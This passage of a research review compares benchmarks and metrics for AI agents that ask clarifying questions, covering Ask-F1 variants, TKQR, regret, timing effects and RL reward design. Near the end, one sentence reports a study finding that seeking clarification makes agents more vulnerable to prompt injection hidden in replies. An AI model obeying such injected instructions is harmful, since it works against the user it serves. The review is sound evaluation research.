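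GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The best recent evidence comes from similar tests. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAGE-Agent's decision rule to the newer Qwen3 models and ran it on ToolSandbox, an environment with 34 tools for a personal assistant. The rule overrode the agent's own choice at every decision point, mostly to ask a question, and made conversations about half a turn longer. It improved on the unmodified agent in only one of 22 test splits. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.15 below SURE-Act, Liu and colleagues' own trained controller. It ranked 15th among the 18 ways of choosing the next step that they compared, just above choosing at random.

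Liu and colleagues stress that they tested one adapted rule, not the whole SAGE-Agent system, so their result is weak evidence against the original. SURE-Act isn't a good example of clarification either. It chose to ask in only 0.36% of decisions in one offline test, and agents made more critical errors with it than without it. Still, one might expect over-asking from a rule that doesn't penalize the first question about each argument. SURE-Act's training, by contrast, penalizes every interaction.

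*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, on a much larger benchmark with a similar design, containing 2,620 problems and 1,827 tools. Each conversation opens with a vague request, such as asking when an upcoming "big game" is. The simulated user knows that the request is about the Los Angeles Lakers in October, and reveals this when asked. The user then makes two follow-up requests.

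The best agent on ToolTurns resolved 69.6% of the requests but completed all three in only 39.8% of conversations, and every model did worse on the follow-ups than on the opening request. A language model judged success, so these rates are not comparable with ClarifyBench's coverage. They suggest that newer models still have trouble with this kind of conversation, though the cause could be poor questions, poor tool use or losing track of what the person said earlier. None of the opening requests in ToolTurns are complete, so its results can't show whether newer models still ask needless questions, as GPT-4o did.

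## How later benchmarks count useful questions

Unlike ClarifyBench, several studies published since HiL-Bench record which of an agent's questions were useful, and most of them report precision, recall and F1. They count different things when calculating these metrics, so the same conversation can get quite different scores.

### One set of questions, four scores

Suppose a test has two tasks. Task A has four blockers, and the agent asks five questions. Three each resolve a new blocker, one repeats an earlier question, and one is irrelevant. Task B is clear, but the agent asks two questions.

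| What counts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any question that targets a blocker, Task A only | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2 × 0.80 × 0.75 / 1.55 = 0.77 |
| Only questions that resolve a new blocker, Task A only | 3/5 | 3/4 | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67 |
| Only questions that resolve a new blocker, both tasks | 3/7 | 3/4 | 2 × 0.43 × 0.75 / 1.18 = 0.55 |
| Only whether the agent asked anything, both tasks | 1/2 | 1/1 | 2 × 0.50 × 1.00 / 1.50 = 0.67 |

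The score of 0.77 follows the published Ask-F1 formula, which credits repeat questions. Without that credit, precision falls from 4/5 to 3/5. Adding Task B doesn't change recall, because a clear task has no blockers to find, but its two needless questions raise the denominator of precision from five to seven.

Scoring only the decision to ask records a single yes or no for each task. The agent was right to ask about Task A and wrong to ask about Task B, so half of its decisions to ask were correct. It also missed no task that needed a question, which gives it an F1 score of 0.67. It would get the same score if it asked one vague question about each task.

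Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly, even when both are called F1 or Ask-F1. A fair comparison would require applying the same counting rule to the original logs from each benchmark.

### A score for asking early

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 419 incomplete tasks, made by deleting details from programming problems in an older benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each task has one to three gaps, and each gap has a reference question and answer. The model being tested has no tools and must reply with either one question or the final code. GPT-4o plays the user and decides by majority vote over three attempts whether the question matches a reference question. If it does, GPT-4o returns the reference answer. Otherwise, it replies that there is no ambiguity on that point.

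The main score is the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), which gives more credit to useful questions that come early. A question that covers a new reference question at turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1), which is 1 at the first turn, then 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. TKQR divides the total by the most the agent could have earned:

TKQR = Σ *hᵢ*/log₂(*i* + 1) ÷ Σ 1/log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *hᵢ* is 1 for a new hit and 0 otherwise. The upper sum covers all *n* turns, and the lower sum stops at the smaller of *n* and *K*, the number of reference questions.

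In Task A, TKQR is 2.13/2.56 = 0.83 if the three hits come first. If the agent asks the irrelevant question first and the repeat third, the hits come at turns 2, 4 and 5, and TKQR falls to 1.45/2.56 = 0.57. F1 is the same for both orders.

Because of the limit on the lower sum, an agent that asks one good question about Task A and then stops gets a perfect TKQR of 1, which is higher than the score of the agent that resolves three blockers. Useless questions also don't always lower the score. If a task has one gap and the agent asks about it first, its TKQR stays at 1 even if it then asks five useless questions.

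Fang and colleagues pair TKQR with a second score, optimal round adherence (ORA), which falls as the number of rounds moves away from an ideal. The ideal is the number of reference questions plus one, for the round in which the model writes the code. But the definition counts only rounds with questions, so an agent that asks exactly the one question it needs would score 0.5. Counting the code-writing round would fix that, but then a model that never asked anything would average about 0.38. Qwen3-235B-A22B asked about one question for every two tasks and scored 0.13, so the results seem to fit the definition as written better.

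All six models in the study did poorly. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest TKQR, at 0.30, while GPT-5 had 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.12. On tasks with two gaps, no model asked both reference questions more than 8% of the time. Letting Claude reason before it replied did not change its TKQR.

However, Claude solved 38% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 49% of the complete versions, while asking only 0.29 questions per task. It must have guessed or inferred many of the missing details. ClarifyCodeBench has no equivalent of HiL-Bench's necessity check, and some of the deleted details can be worked out from the rest of the task. In one task, a program starts with a stack of 100 cards and handles at most 100 requests, each of which adds or removes one card. Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence saying that there is always a card to remove, but this must be true because 100 requests can't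 remove more than 100 cards. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack, a mistake it should have been able to avoid without asking about the deleted sentence.

### Needless questions on complete tasks

*CONTRA*, by several of the same researchers, adds 80 complete tasks to the incomplete ones in ClarifyCodeBench. GPT-4o again matches the questions. Repeated questions earn no credit, and questions about complete tasks count in the denominator of precision, as in the 0.55 row of the example.

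CONTRA is also the name of the method that the study tests. A model first lists many possible questions and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to consistently different outputs on at least one input. The agent then picks from the kept questions one at a time, up to five per task.

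The method averaged 45% precision, 38% recall and an F1 of 41% across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best of three simpler methods had an F1 of 27%. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 24% with a plain prompt to 42%, but the share of incomplete tasks it solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. A large gain in F1 does little to improve the finished code when the model can already guess most of the answers.

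Including complete tasks in the formula also affects the score less than the worked example might suggest. In a separate comparison using Qwen3.8-27B, the coding harness OpenHands asked questions on 26 of the 80 complete tasks, while Claude Code did so on four. OpenHands still had the higher F1, 10.6% to 9.6%.

The reported percentages are precise enough to reconstruct the counts. All the recall figures for complete methods match whole numbers out of 463 reference questions. By this count, OpenHands asked 272 questions and got 39 hits. With a limit of five questions per task, between 26 and 130 of the 272 were about complete tasks. Leaving them out would raise its F1 only to between 11.0% and 12.9%. The false-positive rate, the share of complete tasks on which the agent asks anything, shows this unnecessary asking far more clearly. It is 32.5% for OpenHands and 5% for Claude Code.

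The figure of 463 does not match ClarifyCodeBench's breakdown of its 419 tasks, which implies 690 reference questions. The two studies probably used different versions of the list. If so, even their TKQR scores are not comparable, although the formula and the judge are the same.

### Business requirements and bundled questions

The benchmarks described so far start from complete tasks with information removed. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from 49 real customer projects in which engineers had to draw unstated requirements out of the customer. In one, a warehouse wanted each stack to hold "one product type", and the engineers learned only by asking that different batches of the same product counted as different types. The 49 cases contain 266 such requirements. GLM-5.3 plays the customer and has the full business background, but no information about which requirements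 the benchmark scores.

Like HiL-Bench, FDE-Bench counts repeated questions as relevant, but it differs in how it credits questions. A panel of language models gives credit if a question could have drawn out a requirement, even if the simulated customer's reply didn't mention that requirement. FDE-Bench also calculates Ask-F1 for each run and averages the results, whereas HiL-Bench appears to pool its counts across runs. Runs with no questions are left out of FDE-Bench's average but would lower a pooled score.

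The study covers 18 combinations of model and harness, with three runs per case, and the table shows four of these combinations. First-turn coverage is the share of all requirements that the agent asks about in its first message. The average turn is the mean of the turns at which the agent first asks about each requirement it covers. Quality compares the finished work with the solution the customer accepted, which scores 1.

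| Harness and model | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | First-turn coverage | Average turn | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 38% | 50% | 79% | 1.06 | 0.55 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 67% | 40% | 47% | 63% | 1.05 | 0.54 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.8-Max | 75% | 31% | 42% | 74% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Google's own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 39% | 39% | 44% | 1.01 | 0.40 |

The average turn is misleading without recall because it leaves out requirements that the agent never asked about. Gemini has a nearly perfect average of 1.01, even though it failed to ask about more than half of the requirements. All 18 systems asked nearly all their useful questions in the first message because their instructions told them to clarify before starting work.

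Systems with higher recall generally produced better work (a rank correlation of 0.83), while precision had no clear relationship with quality. The extra questions may not have caused the improvement, since stronger models may be better at both asking and optimising. When Li, Huang and colleagues controlled for differences between models, the correlation between recall and quality was −0.31 and not statistically significant. The best system matched the customer-accepted solution in only 6% of its runs.

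Benchmarks also differ in how they count a message that asks for several things. FDE-Bench splits messages at their question marks. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, splits them into separate pieces of information. Suppose a task has two blockers and the agent asks, "What counts as quick, and which season do you want?" FDE-Bench counts one question that covers two requirements, and iPrefBench counts two successful requests. Both give an F1 of 1. HiL-Bench answers only one blocker per question, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

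Suppose the request had already stated the season, leaving one blocker. Precision on iPrefBench falls to 1/2, but on FDE-Bench it stays at 1 because the single question still matches a requirement. An agent can therefore get higher precision on FDE-Bench by putting all its requests in one long sentence than by listing them as separate questions, although most people would find the list easier to answer.

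### Reasonable questions that match no blocker

Any list of reference questions will leave out some that a person would have been glad to answer. Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*. Their assistant reads a request as someone writes it and asks about possible gaps. They tested it on the 100 public HiL-Bench software tasks, which contain 353 blockers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi-K2.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast took turns simulating the person writing the request, and the blocker registry supplied the answers.

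A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labels each question as a blocker question, a reminder or irrelevant. A reminder matches no blocker but is reasonable given the text so far. An example is asking what should happen if a payment fails when the writer has described only successful payments. Le and colleagues remove reminders before calculating Ask-F1. They also credit up to two questions per blocker, so a first repeat still counts. If the irrelevant question in Task A were a reminder, precision would be 4/4 and F1 would be 0.86, higher than under any of the four rules in the worked example.

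The system compared with the assistant asks questions only after the request is finished, and these questions can't qualify as reminders. Excluding reminders therefore helps only the assistant. Readers can recalculate the results from the published figures, counting reminders as ordinary misses.

| Model | Ask-F1, questions after writing | Ask-F1, questions during writing | Same, with reminders as misses |
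|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 59% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 60% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 63% | 54% |

The assistant's lead shrinks from 15, 12 and 23 points to about 5, 1 and 14. Most of the recall figures match whole numbers out of 104, the number of blockers in the 30 tasks that Le and colleagues held back for testing, so a one-point lead is meaningless. A metric meant to penalise needless interruptions should probably mark a question wrong even if the writer was about to answer it in the next sentence. That does seem unfair, but the question still interrupts someone who would have supplied the detail anyway.

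The evidence for the assistant is clearer on a separate measure, the share of blockers that the simulated writers tried to fix, even if the fix was wrong. Writers tried to fix between 76% and 80% of the blockers when the assistant asked questions during writing and again at the end, compared with 63% to 75% when it asked only at the end.

### Scoring only the decision to ask

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) does not evaluate the content of questions. Its agents shop on a simulated website (WebShop) or do household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld). In half the tasks, the request lacks a detail such as the colour of a product or the object to move. The agent can ask only by choosing an action called "request clarification", without writing a question. If the task is incomplete, the environment then reveals the full request.

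In Matsnev's method, the model reports two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. If the uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask a clarifying question. Using two numbers separates hard tasks from unclear ones, which a single confidence score would mix together. The study compares the method with two single-score methods, using five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, and 100 tasks per setting. Matsnev's method had an average F1 of 0.46 on shopping tasks, against 0.18 and 0.21 for the other methods, and 0.68 on household tasks, against 0.39 and 0.50.

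These are large improvements, but an agent that asks about every task would do as well or better. With half the tasks incomplete, it would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. On shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 scored higher, at 0.76. GPT-5.1 had 27% precision there, which means it asked more often about complete requests than incomplete ones.

F1 can also understate how well an agent decides when to ask, because it doesn't directly count the clear tasks on which the agent correctly stays silent. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about roughly half the incomplete requests and hardly any of the complete ones. It made the right decision 76% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks, yet its F1 of 0.64 was lower than that agent's. When a benchmark includes clear tasks and scores only the decision, plain accuracy or a separate false-positive rate is more informative.

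### Scoring what the agent understood

An agent can ask a good question and still misunderstand the reply. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark that checks for this. Its 100 tasks come from software projects on the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client and decides when to stop, while a second model checks the client's replies for accuracy. Two separate copies of the agent then continue from the point where the conversation ended.

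One copy writes the software without any more help, and the implementation score is the share of tasks that pass every acceptance test. The other copy answers written questions about what the client wants, 512 across all tasks. A judge gives each answer 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partially correct and 0 if it is incorrect, and the clarification score is the average. The copies need to be separate because a written question about refunds, for example, could alert the agent to a rule it had never asked about.

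| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Across the nine models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.89. With 100 tasks, each implementation score has a margin of error of nine or ten points, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest clarification score, even though it also plays the client, the reviewer and the judge, which might have favoured it.

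Correct explanations and passing tests are much less closely related for individual requirements than they are between models. GPT-6 Astra's code passed the tests for about 90% of the requirements it explained correctly and about 83% of those it explained partly or wrongly. If each answer is counted as either fully correct or not, the published percentages imply a correlation between answers and test results of only 0.09 for GPT-6 Astra and no more than about 0.27 for any model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should reject malformed data, then wrote code that converted the data into a valid empty list. In another, it omitted a rule about empty search results from its answer but implemented the rule correctly. The high correlation between models therefore probably reflects general ability, and a good explanation of a particular requirement is only weak evidence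 that the code will satisfy it.

The clarification score is also a weak measure of the questions an agent asks. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41% from the initial request and project files, without talking to the client, although it completed only 6% of the tasks. It completed 49% after normal clarification and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. The number of questions doesn't affect the score either, so an agent that asked 100 would get the same score as one that asked ten if they understood the project equally well.

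## What a question is worth, when it helps and what it costs

Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same credit, although some missing details determine whether a task succeeds and others barely matter. *LHAW* measures this difference by experiment. It takes complete tasks from three agent benchmarks, deletes one or two pieces of information from each request, and runs agents several times on the incomplete version. If every run fails, the missing information is outcome-critical. If some runs succeed but the runs end in different states, it is divergent. If all runs succeed and reach the same end state, it is benign.

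A deletion can also turn the request into a different one that is clear. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", which needs no clarification. A language model judge removes these cases, leaving 285 incomplete tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

The table shows how a question tool affects pass@3 on the 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. Scores are averaged over five models from late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

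| Missing information | Without a question tool | With a question tool |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 94% | 94% |

Nearly all the benefit of asking comes from the outcome-critical tasks. HiL-Bench tries to include only outcome-critical blockers, so it can't show whether an agent would also ask about details it doesn't need.

The classes depend on which agents ran the tasks. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical software tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. One model can apparently infer details that another must ask about, so a benchmark would need to repeat the classification as models improve.

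### Gain per question

*LHAW* also divides the improvement in an agent's score by the number of questions the agent asked. On MCP-Atlas, the question tool raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average checkpoint score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, by 23.3 percentage points. The model asked 186 questions, so it gained about 0.13 points per question.

Gain per question separates models that final scores would not. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points on pass@3, but GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480 questions to do it, gaining 0.07 points per question compared with 0.17 for Claude.

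But the ratio of points gained to total questions depends on the number of runs. The 186 questions came from 300 runs, and 600 runs would have produced about twice as many questions for the same gain in points, halving the ratio. Dividing the gain by the number of questions per run avoids this. Claude asked 0.62 questions per run, so each question was worth about 38 points on the task where it was asked.

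An average also doesn't show how much less the later questions contributed. When told that the user was busy and should not be disturbed, Claude asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Under the normal prompt, it asked 62 more, which added 6.6 points, or 0.11 each. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked another 80, which added only 2.3 points, or 0.03 each. Over 300 runs, 2.3 points is about seven completed tasks, so Claude asked nearly 12 of these questions for each additional task it completed. If each answer takes 5 minutes and each failed task needs an hour of rework, these questions almost exactly break even under the cost rule from the first section.

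### Regret

RegretBench, the benchmark that Ta and colleagues built, puts success and the cost of asking into one score. The user's request has several possible meanings, and the model may ask up to five questions before it answers. The reward for a conversation is

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

*U* is 1 if the model settles on the meaning the user intended and 0 otherwise. *C* is a deduction for every token the model writes. *P* is the sum of penalties for things like asking questions unrelated to the ambiguity or asking after the meaning is already clear. Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the model's reward. The planner uses the benchmark's list of possible meanings and questions that distinguish them.

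GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout both found the right meaning about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 took 1.2 turns on average and earned a reward of 0.79 − 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.66. Llama took 2.1 turns and earned 0.80 − 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.44. The planner's reward was almost 1, so the regret was 0.34 for GPT-4.1 and 0.56 for Llama.

Ta and colleagues also divide regret by the planner's gain over the best immediate answer. A score of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did only as well as the best immediate answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.58 and Llama 0.97. By this measure, Llama's questions were worth almost nothing after their cost, even though the model usually reached the right meaning. Neither a count of questions nor Ask-F1 would show this, because neither compares the conversation with what the model could have achieved without asking.

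The score depends heavily on the penalty per token. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning 74% of the time but had a reward of −4.2, mostly because of a token penalty of 4.6. Tokens are a rough measure of a person's time. The formula penalizes one long question more than two short ones, though many people would prefer the long one. The regret figures also overstate what a model could have saved, because no model has access to the planner's list of meanings.

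### When the answer arrives

A good question can still come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of timing on 84 of *LHAW*'s incomplete tasks. They disabled the question tool and instead supplied the missing information partway through each run, in a user message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They inserted the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps the same model needed when it had the full request. For comparison, they also ran each task with the full request from the start, and without ever supplying the missing information.

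The table gives pass@3 for missing goals, meaning what the agent should produce, and missing inputs, meaning where to find the data.

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
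| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about goals loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The MCP-Atlas results support the claim about goals. Knowing the goal from the start was worth 40 points, and learning it at the 30% mark was worth only a quarter of that. The claim about inputs has weaker support. Knowing the input from the start was worth 24 points, but learning it at the 30% mark was worth only 3, a difference of about one of the 28 pairs of task and model.

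On SWE-Bench Pro, both kinds of information still helped at the 90% mark. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, agents succeeded so rarely that timing made no clear difference. The kind of task therefore seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information.

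The proposed explanation is that an agent becomes committed to its assumptions. If *C(t)* is the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing detail, then

value of the answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C(t)*).

If 75% of the work so far rested on a wrong guess about the goal, the answer can recover at most a quarter of its original value. This bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. The assumption fits programming poorly because an agent can often rewrite a function in one step, which may be why late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of those tasks also needed only one step, so all five answers arrived at the same moment, which would flatten the curve.

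Gulati and colleagues then gave three models a question tool and let them choose when to use it, in 100 TheAgentCompany sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, with the first coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, starting at the 50% mark on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned that the task might be missing critical information and told the models to ask for it, so the questions were not entirely spontaneous, and Gemini asked none despite the instruction.

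The paper describes these questions as too late to clarify goals. That may be right, but the sessions come from the one benchmark where the timing of answers about goals had no measurable effect. An agent can also ask at once only when the request shows that information is missing. In HiL-Bench, an agent has to start work before it can find most of the SQL blockers, so the best time to ask is soon after it finds one.

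### Searching instead of asking

Agents often ask late because they look for the answer first. In DiscoBench, the set of web-research questions from the first section, agents that guessed after a long search did slightly worse than agents that guessed after little or no searching. Tao and colleagues count more than three searches as long. Eight of the nine models did worse after a long search, while MiniMax-M2.7 did slightly better.

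Across all nine models, 230 of 412 quick guesses passed (56%), compared with 236 of 462 guesses after a long search (51%), based on counts worked out from the published pass rates. This difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is more than six points. Agents also probably search longer when a checkpoint is harder, which would lower the pass rate even if searching did no harm.

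The share of ambiguous checkpoints where a model searched at length and then guessed ranged from 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53% for Hunyuan 3.0. A prompt that warned agents of possible ambiguity raised their average F1 for detecting it from 45% to 65%, but they answered only 34% of questions correctly, up from 29%.

### Facts that change the plan

Unlike these measurements, the Ask2Decide benchmark calculates how much a particular fact was worth, using optimisation software. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the benchmark. In each of its 43 tasks, an agent must make a plan, such as a delivery route, a nursing roster or a blend of ingredients. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that are missing from the records.

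In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's return deadline is 11:40 in the records, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't affect the best plan. In the benchmark, this second fact is called a twin. It sounds just as important as the first, so an agent that asks about everything will learn both, while one that thinks about its plan should favour the first.

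To value a fact, the software first gives each plan a loss. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible plan, up to 1. The value of fact *h* is then

Δ(*h*) = min over plans of max(loss if *h* is false, loss if *h* is true).

The value of knowing whether *h* holds is the loss from the safest plan available to an agent that doesn't know. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a 10:00 deadline applies. The shortest route is 100 km but misses the deadline, and a 120 km route meets it. The short route could lose everything, while the long one loses at most 20%, so the fact is worth 0.2. For a twin, the same plan is best whether or not *h* holds, so the value is 0.

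A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride task, vehicle 1's deadline is worth 0.353 to an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 to one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride is worth nothing by itself, but 0.141 once the agent knows all the other facts. Ask-F1 would count each as one blocker, regardless of the order in which the agent learned them.

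The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, including 131 that change the best plan when the agent knows everything else, and 95 twins. The table shows the share of each kind that four models had learned before they submitted their first plan, and how often that plan was impossible to carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter | Twins | Impossible first plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
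| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

The three models that asked regularly learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, all three learned slightly more of the twins than of the facts that mattered. When the models had every fact from the start, only 5–28% of their plans were impossible, so a lack of planning skill does not explain the bad plans.

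It's less clear that the models chose their questions badly. The software calculates what each fact is worth from the actual answer, but the agent has to choose a question before it hears that answer. A 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 changes nothing, but a 9:30 deadline might have, so asking about both vehicles could be sensible. The EVPI calculation in SAGE-Agent avoids this problem by averaging over the possible answers. An agent may be able to rule out some twins in advance, but the labels don't identify which ones.

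The rules also make the facts hard to find. Like ask_human(), the operator answers only specific questions, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. A real dispatcher who was asked "Is anything unusual today?" would probably mention the broken-down truck. The operator can also send at most 15 messages, even though the larger tasks involve many flights, ships or clients. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11 questions per task on those 17 but found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

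### People who leave out the answer

In 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, 19 people played the operator with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They could see the hidden facts and a check of each plan, and they replied in their own words. As noted earlier, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the correcting fact, compared with 7% for a language model given a simple prompt to play the operator. Tang and colleagues then calibrated a simulated operator to the human sessions and used it to test the four models. This simulated operator left out the fact 48% of the time.

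When an agent submits a wrong plan, the uncalibrated operator gives it the answer without a penalty, so the agent can skip the questions, submit a guess and use the correction to fix it. Even with the calibrated operator, GLM-5.3 Flash's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after up to two revisions, although the model asked almost no questions. Ask2Decide therefore uses the first plan as its main measure of asking and reports the final plan separately.

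DeepSeek's first plan was impossible less often with real people (33% of sessions) than with the uncalibrated operator (48%), but its final plan was impossible slightly more often (8% versus 6%). With so few sessions, either difference could be due to chance. The participants were also reading from notes. Someone working from memory might leave out more, or might know the job well enough to volunteer the crucial fact.

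Larger studies of customer service agents have also found that simulated users behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The simulated customers gave complete information earlier and objected less when the agent made a mistake. The study calls this an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. It also found that more capable models do not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

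In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also chose 18 tasks on which the agent had averaged 50% success with a simulated customer, and had people play the customer instead. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45%, with 51% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator can therefore give a success rate that is about right for one group of users and much too high for another.

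HiL-Bench's simulated user always gives the exact answer, so a high score doesn't show how an agent would handle replies like "no, that's wrong" or "the usual one". Ask-F1 would also need to change to work with imperfect answers. If a person replied vaguely to a good question and the agent had to ask again, its score would fall for using two questions to resolve one blocker, even though the person caused the second question. RegretBench has the same problem. Llama 4 Maverick found the right meaning 77% of the time with both cooperative and contradictory users, but its reward fell from 0.56 to 0.49 with the contradictory ones because they took more turns.

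### What asking costs

According to *LHAW*, a question interrupts the person and delays the work, and too many questions reduce the person's trust in the agent. The benchmarks measure interruption only indirectly, by counting questions, turns or tokens. None measures how long someone takes to return to what they were doing, or at what point a user gives up on an agent that keeps asking.

A simulated user who replies at once leaves out the delay an agent could face with a real person. That delay matters more if answers lose value as quickly as they did for goals on MCP-Atlas. An agent might ask about the file format at its second step and keep working while the person is in a meeting. If the reply comes halfway through the run, the answer has lost most of its value, even though the agent asked at the right time. Pausing until the reply came would preserve that value but leave the agent idle.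 The agent could also do the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, but the benchmarks covered here don't test whether it can identify them.

Asking also opens another way for untrusted text to reach the agent, for instance when a reply includes text copied from an email or web page. Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that seeking clarification made agents built on ten leading models more vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads.

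## How agents are trained to ask

Stronger instructions can make an agent ask more questions, but HiL-Dynamics found that wording that works in one harness may do little in another. Training changes the model itself. Recent work mostly uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. If a program can calculate the reward by checking each attempt against known facts, nobody has to grade by hand.

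HiL-Bench already has such a checker, because ask_human() compares every question with the blocker registry. Elfeki and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, in the SWE-agent harness. They did separate training runs for SQL and software, each with 120 tasks for training and the other 30 for testing.

### What each question earns

Ask-F1 would make a poor reward by itself. It gives one number at the end of a long run, which tells the model little about which of its questions were good. Elfeki and colleagues therefore reward each question as it happens. A question that hits a blocker earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one costs 0.1. At the end, the agent also earns the share of the task's blockers that it found. With *h* hits, *w* wasted questions and *k* blockers, the total is

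*R* = 0.3*h* − 0.1*w* + *h*/*k*.

The table applies this to the three agents from the Ask-F1 section, plus one that asks perfectly. The task has five blockers.

| Agent | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Asks 2 questions, 2 hits | 57.1% | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Asks 50 questions, 4 hits | 14.5% | 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6 |
| Asks 5 questions, 5 hits | 100% | 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 |

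The agent that asks 50 questions scores higher than the silent one on Ask-F1 but far lower on the training reward. The deduction for repeats also closes the loophole in the published Ask-F1 formula.

Suppose the agent's next question has probability *p* of hitting a new blocker. It gains 0.3 + 1/*k* if it hits and loses 0.1 if it misses, so asking pays when

*p* > 0.1 / (0.4 + 1/*k*).

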